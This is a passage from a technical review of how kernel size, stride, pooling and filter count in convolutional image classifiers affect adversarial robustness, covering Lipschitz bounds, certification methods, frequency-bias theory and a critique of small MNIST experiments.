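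With the same weights, a layer has a Lipschitz constant no larger at a stride above 1 than at stride 1. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) explains that the strided layer's matrix is the stride-1 matrix with some rows deleted. Kernel sizes can't be compared this way, because a larger kernel has different weights, and their typical size depends on k. He initialisation, for example, gives them a variance of 2/(c · k²).

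The table shows this calculation for an untrained first layer with three input channels and 64 filters. It uses the standard estimate that a random matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of about σ(√rows + √columns). The last column applies the same estimate to an exact method. At stride 1, a convolution maps a wave pattern to one of the same frequency, so it acts on each frequency through a separate 64 × 3 matrix. The layer's constant is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. At stride s, s² frequencies share one matrix.

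| Layer | Overlap factor | ‖W‖ | Upper bound | Estimated constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, stride 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 8 |
| 7 × 7, stride 1 | 7 | 2.3 | 16.4 | 8 |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 5 |
| 4 × 4, stride 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

At stride 1, the larger kernel raises the bound by half but hardly changes the constant, so the overlap factor alone is a poor guide to the effect of kernel size. Increasing the stride from 1 to 2 lowers the constant, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that stride does not affect the typical gradient. Both can be true because the constant describes only the direction that the layer magnifies most, and later layers with random weights rarely depend on that direction.

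The ℓ∞ constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one filter, so stride does not affect it. Under He initialisation this sum grows roughly in proportion to k, because a k × k filter has k² times as many weights per channel as a 1 × 1 filter, but each weight is 1/k the size.

Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) later tightened the ℓ2 bound in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*. They replace ‖W‖ with a norm of the kernel as a four-dimensional array, and this norm is never larger than ‖W‖. Their version for strided layers has the same factor of ceil(k/s). At stride 1, their bound is at most k times the true constant. Computing it takes the same time for any image size, while the exact method needs a separate matrix decomposition for each of the n² frequencies of an n × n input. The exact method also assumes that the image wraps around at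 its edges. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) shows that an earlier upper bound of this kind, derived for images that wrap around, also holds with ordinary zero padding.

The main problem with multiplying the bounds for single layers is that it assumes every layer's worst case occurs at once, and better bounds for each layer do not fix this. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested this on a small network with two convolutional layers, both with 4 × 4 kernels and stride 2, and two fully connected layers. After ordinary training, the bound for the whole network was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median guaranteed distance was 0.012, while DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needed a median perturbation of 0.97. An error that large would hide any plausible difference between kernel sizes.

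Training the network to have a large margin relative to its Lipschitz bound made the bound much more accurate. The factor of 40 fell to 1.4, and the median guaranteed distance rose to 1.02. Worst-case bounds are thus informative mainly for networks trained to satisfy them.

### How max pooling passes changes and gradients

If no input to a max-pooling layer changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than ε, so max pooling never magnifies a change in ℓ∞. A single window does not magnify a change in ℓ2 either, but overlapping windows can pass the same change to several outputs. The counting argument bounds the resulting magnification by a factor of ceil(m/s) for windows of width m and stride s.

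Max pooling with a 5 × 5 window and stride 1 has a constant of 5, and a simple example reaches it. Suppose a feature map is zero everywhere and an attacker raises one value by 0.1. All 25 windows that contain this value now output 0.1, so the output changes by √25 × 0.1 = 0.5. In a real feature map, one value is rarely the maximum in all 25 of its windows. Repetition can also strengthen the features that support the correct class, which increases the margin, so a factor of 5 in the bound doesn't necessarily make the network five times easier to fool. Experiments with a 5 × 5 max pool, described later, measure the actual effect.

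Average pooling over a single m × m window has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1/m, but overlap between windows at stride s can raise it to ceil(m/s)/m. The constant is 1/2 for the usual 2 × 2 pool with stride 2, compared with 1 for max pooling. It is also 1 for a 5 × 5 average pool with stride 1, so average pooling is guaranteed to reduce a perturbation's ℓ2 norm only if its windows overlap little or not at all.

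Tsuzuku and colleagues used this property in a 16-layer network for recognising house numbers, replacing 1 × 1 convolutions of stride 2 with a 2 × 2 average pool followed by a 1 × 1 convolution. The median guaranteed distance rose from about 0.03 to more than 0.08, and accuracy fell from 96% to 86%. But they also trained the network for ten times as much robustness, so the result does not isolate the effect of pooling.

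The two kinds of pooling also pass gradients differently. In the example below, 2 × 2 windows with stride 2 cover a 4 × 4 map, and their maxima are 7, 6, 8 and 9. In the example, the derivatives of a score with respect to the four pooled values are 1, 2, −3 and 1.

```
Input          Gradient, max pooling    Gradient, average pooling

1  3 | 2  0     0   0 | 0   0            0.25   0.25 | 0.5    0.5
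7  4 | 5  6     1   0 | 0   2            0.25   0.25 | 0.5    0.5
-----+-----    -------+-------          -------------+-------------
2  8 | 1  3     0  -3 | 0   0           -0.75  -0.75 | 0.25   0.25
0  5 | 9  4     0   0 | 1   0           -0.75  -0.75 | 0.25   0.25
```

Max pooling passes each derivative to the largest value in its window and nothing to the other three, while average pooling passes a quarter of the derivative to each value. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient is √15 ≈ 3.9 with max pooling and half that with average pooling. The ℓ1 norm is 7 in both cases, so an ℓ∞ attack directly on these 16 values would have the same first-order effect. The advantage of average pooling against ℓ∞ attacks on the image depends on earlier layers, whose weights of mixed sign make many of the spread-out contributions cancel before reaching the pixels.

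### Does pooling smooth gradients?

The claim that pooling smooths gradients can mean that it makes them smaller, that it makes them vary less between nearby inputs, or that it blurs the features. These are separate properties, and max pooling has none of them in general:

| Meaning | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gradients | Yes in ℓ2, by a factor of m if the windows do not overlap | No. It passes the full ℓ2 norm if the windows do not overlap |
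| Gradients that vary less between nearby inputs | The layer is linear, so it adds no variation of its own | No. The gradient jumps when a different value wins |
| Blurred features | Yes. A checkerboard of +0.1 and −0.1 averages to zero | No. The same checkerboard on a flat map raises every output by 0.1 |

Max pooling passes an isolated high value through unchanged. It ignores small movements of a feature within a window, though, which may be why people describe it as smoothing.

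The gradient can jump by a large amount. In the top right window of the example, the two largest values are 6 and 5. Lowering the 6 and raising the 5 by slightly more than 0.5 each reverses their order. The derivative of 2 then moves to the neighbouring position, which changes the gradient by 2√2 ≈ 2.8 in ℓ2 norm, more than the gradient's own norm of 2 in that window.

Max pooling can also mask gradients. Suppose the two largest values in a window are 6 and 5, the pooled value contributes to the score with weight 2, and an attacker may lower each value by up to 3. The gradient is nonzero only at the largest value, so a single-step attack such as FGSM lowers the 6 to 3 and leaves the 5 unchanged. A linear approximation predicts that the score will fall by 2 × 3 = 6, but the pooled value falls only to 5, so the score falls by 2. An iterated attack such as PGD recomputes the gradient and lowers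 the 5 as well, so the score falls by the full 6. A network with max pooling can therefore appear more robust to FGSM than it is to PGD.

Some of the resistance is real, however. To lower the pooled value to 3, an ℓ2 attacker has to lower the 6 by 3 and the 5 by 2, which takes a perturbation of size √13 ≈ 3.6 instead of 3. If all four values in a window are equal, lowering the maximum takes a perturbation twice as large as lowering one value. To raise the maximum, the attacker only has to raise the largest value. Max pooling thus makes it harder to suppress a feature than to create one, but an attacker can often choose to create one.

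### Certification through pooling layers

Attacks give only an upper bound on the true adversarial distance, while formal verification gives a lower bound, called the certified radius. It proves that no perturbation within this radius changes the prediction. Because verification does not rely on gradient-based attacks, gradient masking cannot inflate the certified radius.

*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) computes certified radii for convolutional networks with pooling. It starts from a trial radius ε and finds a range that contains each intermediate value under every perturbation up to that size. Within this range, it encloses each nonlinear function between two linear functions. Substituting these back through the layers bounds each score above and below by linear functions of the pixels, whose extreme values over all allowed perturbations are given by the dual norm from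 the theory of gradient size. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every competing score, ε is safe and the method tries a larger radius. Otherwise it tries a smaller one.

Only max pooling needs an enclosure, because convolution and average pooling are already linear. The top right window of the example shows how loose the bounds from Xiao, Ma and colleagues' *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) can be. If each value can change by up to ε ≤ 0.5, the 6 remains the maximum and the enclosure is exact. For larger ε, the lower bound is still x, the perturbed value of the 6. The upper bound is a straight line that rises from 5 + ε, when x is at its lowest, to 6 + ε, when x is at its highest. At the unperturbed input, this line gives 5.5 + ε, while the true maximum is 6. The gap is therefore ε − 0.5,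 or 2.5 for ε = 3, and later layers can magnify it. Larger windows contain more values, so the second-largest is more likely to be close to the largest and the gap is probably wider.

The certified radius depends heavily on the choice of enclosure. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses the linear bounds that enclose the smallest volume around the max-pooling function alone. But pooling usually follows a ReLU, which has its own enclosure, and the tightest bounds for one layer may not be the tightest for the two together. The 2024 method, MaxLin, has an upper bound that is provably the tightest for a standard ReLU enclosure and pooling combined. On the same five-layer MNIST network, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0129 with CNN-Cert, 0.0182 with the 2022 bounds and 0.0271 with MaxLin, so the increase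 reflects tighter bounds rather than a more robust network.

Boopathy and colleagues also compared a LeNet with pooling to one without. Which network looks more robust depends on whether one compares certified radii or the distances found by attacks. The table also includes MaxLin's radii for what appears to be the same pooled network, since the CNN-Cert figures in the two papers match.

| Average distance on MNIST | ℓ∞, with pooling | ℓ∞, without pooling | ℓ2, with pooling | ℓ2, without pooling |
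|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by CNN-Cert | 0.0120 | 0.0273 | 0.065 | 0.205 |
| Certified by MaxLin | 0.0209 | not reported | 0.118 | not reported |
| Found by attacks | 0.171 | 0.124 | 5.13 | 3.78 |

The certified radii are two to three times larger without pooling, while the attacks needed perturbations about 36% larger with pooling. Each network's true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between these two measurements, so either network could be more robust. MaxLin alone removes 58% of the pooled network's deficit in ℓ∞ and 37% in ℓ2, so much of the deficit came from the enclosure. This weakens Boopathy and colleagues' suggestion that certified radii could help to search for robust architectures. The comparison also covers only one network of each kind and ten test images.

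The gap between certificates and attacks is especially wide in ℓ2, at a factor of 78 for the pooled network. One cause is that standard methods enclose the round ℓ2 ball in a box before bounding a layer. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids this for ReLU layers and can tighten the bounds by a factor of up to √n for a layer with n inputs. Another cause is that most methods enclose each neuron separately. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that this limits accuracy even for plain ReLUs, but that enclosing neurons jointly is much slower. It proposes joint enclosure only for a small set of neurons whose separate bounds are poor.

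As with pooling, certified bounds make it hard to judge how the number of filters affects robustness. Boopathy and colleagues certified two four-layer networks on MNIST, one with 5 filters per layer and one with 20. The certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.049 for the narrow network and 0.034 for the wide one, but the attacks needed a perturbation of 0.149 for both. The wide network's certified radius is probably smaller because its bounds are looser, not because it is less robust.

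These certificates can't be used to compare kernel sizes, because all the purely convolutional networks in the study have 3 × 3 kernels. CNN-Cert's running time may discourage the use of larger ones, since it grows as k⁴ for k × k kernels. Going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 would multiply it by about 30.

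## Theory of kernel size and image frequencies

Lipschitz bounds apply to every change in a layer's input, coarse or fine. Kernel size also affects which changes a layer responds to, because a large filter can separate coarse patterns from fine ones more sharply than a small filter. This could matter for robustness if attacks rely mainly on fine patterns, a common claim that holds only for some datasets and training methods.

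### The frequency response of a filter

Any row of pixels is a sum of waves. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes per pixel, which ranges from 0 (uniform brightness) to 1/2 (alternating light and dark pixels). Low frequencies carry the broad shapes in an image, and high frequencies carry the fine detail. Images also contain waves in other directions, but one row is enough to show what kernel size does.

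A convolution with stride 1 keeps a wave's frequency and changes only its height and position. The frequency response H(f) is the factor by which the filter multiplies the height of a wave of frequency f. For a symmetric filter with weight wⱼ at offset j from its centre,

H(f) = Σⱼ wⱼ cos(2πfj)

At a quarter of a cycle per pixel, the wave repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0. A 3-tap average (a tap is one weight) centred on a 1 gives (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3. A 15-tap average centred on the same pixel covers a 1 at the centre, −1 at offsets ±2, 1 at ±4 and −1 at ±6, with zeros elsewhere. These add up to −1, so the average is −1/15, which means the wave changes sign and keeps 1/15 of its height.

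A small filter can still remove the finest detail completely. At half a cycle per pixel, the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 centred on a 1 gives (−1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0. Both averages let some of that wave through:

| Filter | f = 0 | f = 1/8 | f = 1/4 | f = 3/8 | f = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-tap average | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 15-tap average | 1 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
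| 15-tap low-pass filter | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The filter in the last row, a standard design that multiplies a sinc function by a Hann window, passes nearly everything at 1/8 and almost nothing at 3/8. No symmetric 3-tap filter can do this, because its response is a constant plus a single cosine, which changes slowly with frequency. A 15-tap filter's response can combine seven cosines. A small kernel can therefore suppress fine detail but can't cut it off sharply, and the remaining detail can cause aliasing if the next step shrinks the feature map.

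A large kernel does not necessarily learn a sharp cut-off, though, because the filter it learns depends on training. For example, a 15 × 15 kernel with a central weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere copies its input and passes all frequencies.

### What gradient descent favours in linear networks

A network with more weights than it needs can fit the training images in many ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to reach some of these solutions rather than others. According to *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (2023), this bias depends on the architecture, the initial weights, the optimisation algorithm and the data.

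The exact results are for linear networks, which have no ReLUs or max pooling. With two classes, such a network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, β · x, whose sign decides the class. The margin-over-gradient estimate is exact here, so the ℓ2 adversarial distance of a correctly classified image is |β · x|/‖β‖₂. Fully connected and convolutional linear networks can represent the same classifiers, so any difference in their robustness comes from the β that training finds.

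*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar et al., 2018) proves that a fully connected linear network of any depth converges to the hard-margin support vector machine. This classifier has the weight vector β with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that score every training image at least 1 in the correct direction. The nearest training image is 1/‖β‖₂ from the boundary, so no linear classifier that separates the training set keeps its nearest training image at a larger ℓ2 distance.

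Full-width convolutional networks, whose kernels are as wide as the image, converge to a different solution. The Fourier coefficients of β, written β̂, are the heights of the waves that make it up. With L layers, gradient descent favours a β̂ with a small ℓ_{2/L} penalty. For two layers, this penalty is the ℓ1 norm, and keeping it small favours classifiers that use few waves.

Suppose the training set consists of an image x in one class and −x in the other, and x is the sum of two waves with ℓ2 lengths 0.8 and 0.6. The length of x is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The fully connected network uses both waves, so its adversarial distance is 1. The two-layer full-width network uses only the stronger wave, so an attacker only has to cancel that one, and the distance is 0.8. If x consisted of 100 waves, each about 0.1 long, this network's distance would fall to about 0.1.

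The ℓ1 norm of a list of D numbers is between 1 and √D times its ℓ2 norm, so on images with D pixels, the minimum distance of the two-layer full-width network is at least 1/√D of the fully connected network's. The full-width network is also the most robust linear classifier when the attack is instead limited by the largest Fourier coefficient of the perturbation, so which architecture is more robust depends on the norm used to limit the attack.

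### Kernels narrower than the image

Practical kernels are much narrower than the image. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2022), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, studied two-layer linear networks with kernels of any width K on one-dimensional inputs of width D. They calculated the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute a given β. This cost matters because, in many classification problems, gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. For inputs with one channel, the two extremes have simple formulas:

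- For K = 1, the cost is 2√D · ‖β‖₂.
- For K = D, the cost is 2‖β̂‖₁.

A network with one-pixel kernels therefore favours the same classifier as a fully connected network, the one with the largest minimum ℓ2 distance. Widening the kernel from one pixel to the whole image can reduce that distance but cannot increase it. For kernel sizes in between, the cost has no simple formula. It is the solution of a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem, and is already complicated at K = 2.

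The number of filters has no effect on the cost if the input has one channel, so adding filters to a linear network on greyscale images should not change its robustness. This agrees with the path-counting result for random networks. With several input channels, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the number of filters has no effect once there are at least K per input channel, and they conjecture that one per channel is enough. Their experiments supported the conjecture for linear networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for ReLU networks on MNIST.

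*The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) directly studies how kernel size affects robustness, also in linear convolutional networks. It uses the theory of implicit bias to derive upper and lower bounds on robustness that depend on kernel size and depth. The paper concludes that robustness decreases as kernels get larger and networks get deeper, and its experimental results on popular image datasets closely follow the trends in the bounds. These results are important evidence because robustness could still rise and fall between the bounds.

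Both directions agree with the earlier results. The distance is largest for one-pixel kernels, and in full-width networks a larger L lowers the exponent 2/L, which favours even fewer waves. One would expect the opposite if large kernels made networks robust by smoothing their input. But linear networks classify images poorly, with about 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the result may not carry over to practical networks.

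Weight sharing can also make a network less robust to perturbations that have no fine detail. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained networks to distinguish two images, one per class. A convolutional network whose output did not change when the image shifted was much less robust in ℓ2 than a fully connected one, and its robustness dropped steeply as the images got larger. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. If shifting the image must not change the score, every pixel needs the same weight, so the score depends only on total brightness. Suppose one image has a single pixel of value 1, the other has a single pixel of value −1, and all other pixels are 0. Both images are at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary of the best linear classifier, but only 1/√d from that of the shift-invariant one, where d is the number of pixels (0.036 for a 784-pixel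 MNIST image). The smallest perturbation that reaches the shift-invariant boundary changes all pixels equally, so it has the lowest possible frequency.

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that implicit bias from either the optimisation algorithm or the architecture can still strongly affect the robustness of linear models after adversarial training.

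### The argument from small kernels to high-frequency attacks

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, proposed that small kernels are one cause of high-frequency perturbations. The journal version, by Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, extends the experiments to more datasets. Anyone who wants to conclude that larger kernels make networks more robust needs five premises:

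1. A filter that covers few pixels cannot respond to only a narrow band of frequencies.
2. Training therefore makes networks with small kernels rely more on high frequencies.
3. Attacks change the features that the network relies on.
4. Adversarial perturbations are therefore mainly high-frequency.
5. A network that relies less on high frequencies is harder to fool.

The first premise, the Fourier uncertainty principle, is correct, but a filter with a wide frequency band can still respond mostly to low frequencies. For example, the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 has about 92% of its energy (the squared amplitudes of its waves) below a quarter of a cycle per pixel.

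Ortega Caro and colleagues present a theorem that smaller kernels concentrate the energy of a linear network's β in high frequencies, but their proof does not establish this. By the uncertainty principle, a filter's energy outside a few pixels and its energy outside the low frequencies can't both be very small. Shrinking the kernel therefore raises the minimum possible amount of high-frequency energy, but the actual amount can still fall. The proof also assumes that the low-frequency share of several layers combined is at most the product of their separate shares, which is not always true. For example, applying (1, 2, 1)/4 twice gives the filter (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16, which has 98.5% of its energy below a quarter of a cycle per pixel, while the assumption would allow at most 85%. Support for the second premise therefore has to come from experiments.

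### Evidence that small kernels favour high frequencies

In the most direct experiment, the researchers trained linear convolutional networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with kernels from 3 × 3 up to 32 × 32, the full width of the image. The share of β's energy above a fixed cut-off frequency fell as the kernels got larger, and the drop was greater with three hidden layers than with one. They chose the cut-off arbitrarily, so the direction of the trend is more informative than its size.

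They also hid a signal in the CIFAR-10 images to test which frequencies each architecture can learn. For each class, they drew a random pattern, kept only a narrow band of its frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that detects the pattern can classify the image from it alone. All architectures reached nearly 100% accuracy with a low-frequency signal. The results for linear networks with medium and high frequencies were very different, as these accuracies for one and three hidden layers show:

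| Architecture | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41%, 46% | 41%, 41% |
| Full-width convolution | 41%, 40% | 41%, 41% |
| Small kernels with separate weights at each position | 44%, 47% | 46%, 55% |
| Small kernels with shared weights | 50%, 94% | 54%, 98% |

Without a hidden signal, the linear networks reached 35% to 41%, so the fully connected and full-width networks barely used the high-frequency signal. The deep network with small shared kernels used it almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that small convolutional kernels make high frequencies easier to learn.

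The experiment is weaker evidence for the explanation based on the uncertainty principle. That principle applies equally to small kernels with separate weights at each position, yet networks with those kernels learned much less from the high-frequency signal. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that the bias requires weight sharing as well as small kernels. Another difficulty is that Jagadeesan and colleagues found that one-pixel kernels in a two-layer linear network on greyscale images favour the same classifier as a fully connected network, which has less of a high-frequency bias. If training runs long enough to reach that classifier, the bias must weaken again at some kernel size below 3 × 3, the smallest in the experiment.

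A similar pattern appears in vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine them mostly without convolutions. Their first layer is usually a convolution whose kernel size and stride both equal the patch size. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of these networks had more low-frequency energy than those of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network trained only to about 80% accuracy to match the transformers. Smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations, and separate weights for each patch gave lower-frequency ones. Caro and colleagues found a similar effect of patch size on ImageNet with patches 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, but these large pretrained networks may also differ in other ways.

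### Are adversarial perturbations mainly high-frequency?

The third premise holds exactly for ℓ2 attacks on a two-class linear network, because the shortest successful perturbation is a multiple of β. Ortega Caro and colleagues tested several types of network with ten classes and found only moderate rank correlations, from 0.24 to 0.50, between the spectra of the learned features and those of the perturbations. They suggest that an attack can change the prediction by using only some of the features.

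An ℓ∞ attack can also add high frequencies that the network does not rely on. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a square wave. About 19% of a square wave's energy lies at three or more times the original frequency. But the differences between architectures also appeared under ℓ2 attacks, so this effect does not explain them.

The fourth premise is the weakest because it fails for some datasets. Caro and colleagues measured the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. This frequency was higher with small kernels than with full-width ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but this pattern did not hold on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The 2020 preprint also found no difference between architectures on MNIST and attributes this to the lack of useful high-frequency information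 in the digits. The journal version describes the effect as independent of the dataset, but its results do not support this.

Caro and colleagues cite two earlier studies that suggest the data also matters. Maiya and colleagues (2021) found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations varied between datasets and correlated with image statistics. Wang and colleagues (2020) found that models that relied on lower frequencies were less accurate on CIFAR-10. If high frequencies help to classify the images, a network that ignores them may lose clean accuracy.

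Training also affects the frequencies of adversarial perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at several points during ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Early perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency, and later ones were smaller and higher-frequency. This fits the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first, which *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* calls spectral bias. The preprint also cites a 2019 finding by Yin and colleagues that adversarially trained networks have lower-frequency perturbations than ordinarily trained ones. A kernel that filters out high frequencies should therefore help less after adversarial training, because attacks then rely less on those frequencies.

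These experiments do not support the fifth premise. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 fooled every CIFAR-10 network on at least 99.7% of images, regardless of its kernels or the frequency of the perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues write that larger kernels reduce the high-frequency bias but not the overall susceptibility to attack. Networks with standard training nearly always fail at this budget, so these networks may still differ in adversarial distance.

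The preprint's only hint about adversarial distance is the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations' spectra, which is proportional to the ℓ2 length of the perturbations. For linear networks with one hidden layer, the norm was 20.8 when fully connected, 20.7 with small kernels and 17.5 with full-width kernels. For ReLU networks, it was 24.6 with small kernels and 20.6 with full-width ones. If these lengths reflect adversarial distance, the networks with the largest kernels were the easiest to fool, as the linear theory predicts. But the preprint does not name the attack that produced these perturbations, and PGD, for one, does not search for the shortest perturbation. The ReLU networks also differed in clean accuracy, which was 63% with small kernels and 52% with full-width ones.

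## One-at-a-time experiments on a small digit classifier

Among the small ReLU networks that Burkard and Lagesse trained on MNIST that differed only in kernel size, the one with the smallest kernels was the least robust, whereas the theory of linear networks predicts that larger kernels make a network easier to fool. Increasing the stride or the size of the pooling windows reduced robustness much more than any change in kernel size.

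### How the distances were measured

The control has 5 × 5 kernels, stride 1, 2 × 2 max pooling, and 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers. Burkard and Lagesse trained it on unperturbed images with stochastic gradient descent until it reached at least 98% accuracy. Every other model differs from the control in one setting. Burkard and Lagesse rejected any model that could not reach 98%.

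They attacked every model with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that turns an image into a chosen class. Running it on many images for every model would have taken too long, so they picked one representative image per digit. To choose it, they attacked 100 images of each digit on the control, averaged the distances to each target class, and kept the image whose distances were closest to the averages. They then ran 90 attacks on each model, one from each of the ten images to each of the nine wrong digits.

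They report the mean of these distances for each model. This mean is larger than the usual adversarial distance, which is measured only to the nearest wrong class. For the control, the mean was 2.28, the shortest distance 1.21 and the longest 3.84. Pixel values span a range of 1, so an ℓ2 distance of 2.28 spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each by about 0.08.

Two networks with identical settings still differ a little, because training starts from random weights. Burkard and Lagesse therefore trained the control 100 times and attacked all the copies. The mean distance varied between copies with a standard deviation of 0.03. Burkard and Lagesse call an effect low if it is three to five standard deviations, medium if five to seven, and high if more than seven.

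### Kernel size, pooling and stride

The last column converts each difference from the control into standard deviations:

| Setting changed | Mean distance | Difference from control | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.28 | | |
| 2 × 2 kernels | 2.05 | −0.23 | −7.7 |
| 3 × 3 kernels | 2.17 | −0.11 | −3.7 |
| 4 × 4 kernels | 2.21 | −0.07 | −2.3 |
| 5 × 5 kernels (same as control) | 2.23 | −0.05 | −1.7 |
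| 6 × 6 kernels | 2.26 | −0.02 | −0.7 |
| 2 × 2 pooling (same as control) | 2.29 | +0.01 | +0.3 |
| 3 × 3 pooling | 2.18 | −0.10 | −3.3 |
| 4 × 4 pooling | 1.92 | −0.36 | −12 |
| 5 × 5 pooling | 1.89 | −0.39 | −13 |
| 6 × 6 pooling | 1.84 | −0.44 | −14.7 |
| Stride 2 | 1.60 | −0.68 | −22.7 |

These multiples are rough because the standard deviation is rounded to one digit. The value for stride 2 could be between 19 and 27, but the conclusion would be the same.

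Stride 2 reduced the mean distance by 30%, the shortest distance by 28% and the longest by 27%. Since all three fell by about the same proportion, the distance to the nearest wrong class probably did too. The result therefore matters whether an attacker wants a particular digit or will accept any wrong answer.

Most of the damage appears when the pooling window grows from 3 × 3 to 4 × 4. The results for 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 windows are too close to rank with confidence, because each comes from a single network and the difference between two such networks has a standard deviation of about 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.04.

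The experiment shows that very small kernels make this network less robust, but it doesn't show that kernels larger than 5 × 5 help. Distances rise steadily from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6, and Burkard and Lagesse conclude that larger kernels contribute to robustness. But the distance for 6 × 6 kernels, 2.26, is slightly below the control's average and within the range of the three tested models that repeat the control's settings. Those models, one each in the series for kernels, pooling and activation functions, gave 2.23, 2.29 and 2.25.

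Even the effect of 3 × 3 kernels, the most common size in modern networks, is uncertain. The 3 × 3 network's result is 3.7 standard deviations below the average of the 100 controls but only 0.06 below that of the 5 × 5 network in the same series.

The measured distances are upper bounds, but this doesn't seriously weaken the main results. The gap between the control and the strided network would be misleading only if the attack had missed much closer adversarial examples on the control. Nothing suggests that it did, and the attack succeeded every time.

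### More filters

Burkard and Lagesse also repeatedly doubled the number of filters, from 32 and 64 up to 512 and 1,024. They report that the mean distance increased slightly and classify the effect as low, which they define as a difference of 0.09 to 0.15 (about 4% to 7% of the control's distance).

That is a small gain for such a large change. Without padding, the largest network has about 21.3 million parameters, 37 times as many as the control. Burkard and Lagesse do not give the individual distances, so we can't tell whether the gain continued up to the largest network or stopped earlier.

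### Errors in the summary table

The paper's summary table almost certainly reverses the effects of kernel size and stride. The table lists smaller kernels as increasing adversarial distance and a stride of 1 as lowering it, but the measured distances and the text discussing them show the opposite in both cases. Burkard and Lagesse also chose 6 × 6 kernels and a stride of 1 when they tried to build the most robust network they could.

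Burkard's 2017 University of Washington thesis reports the same experiments and contains the same two errors. A third entry in both summary tables is also doubtful. According to it, high rates of input dropout reduce the variation in distance between pairs of digits, but the standard deviation across pairs rose from 0.93 in the control to 1.02 at 50% dropout.

Burkard and Lagesse's explanation for their results has a similar problem. They suggest that settings that reduce overfitting, such as dropout and pooling, also increase adversarial distance. Overfitting means learning details of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. Designers use larger pooling windows to reduce it, as the paper says, but larger windows made the networks easier to fool. Burkard and Lagesse also note that the number of units and layers should have mattered more if overfitting were the cause.

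### The combined "secure" model

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Applying it to the input image was the only change that clearly increased the mean distance, which rose from 2.37 at a dropout rate of 10% to 2.57 at 40% and 2.63 at 50%.

Burkard and Lagesse then combined the best value of each setting in one network. It had 40% dropout on the input, 10% dropout on the fully connected layer, 6 × 6 kernels, stride 1, 2 × 2 pooling, ReLUs and random initial kernel weights. Its mean distance was 2.58, compared with 2.57 for 40% input dropout alone, so the other changes added almost nothing.

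We would expect this from the separate results, because the stride, pooling window and activation function were the same as in the control, and 6 × 6 kernels had made no difference on their own. The combined model does not show whether harmful settings, such as a larger stride and larger pooling windows, make each other worse.

Burkard and Lagesse also tested the combined model on adversarial examples that only just fooled the original network, and it misclassified as few as 2% of them. They take this as evidence that the combined model is more secure, inferring that the original network's close adversarial examples no longer exist on it. But an image that barely crosses one network's decision boundary will often stay on the correct side of another's, even if both networks are equally robust. The direct attack on the combined model is much better evidence, and it found adversarial examples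 only 13% further away than for the original network.

### Smaller maps and missing settings

Changing the stride or the pooling window also changes how many values reach the fully connected layer. The size of that change depends on the padding and the pooling stride, which both the paper and the thesis omit from their lists of the control's settings. By contrast, *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which uses a similar MNIST network, states that its 2 × 2 pooling windows have a stride of two pixels.

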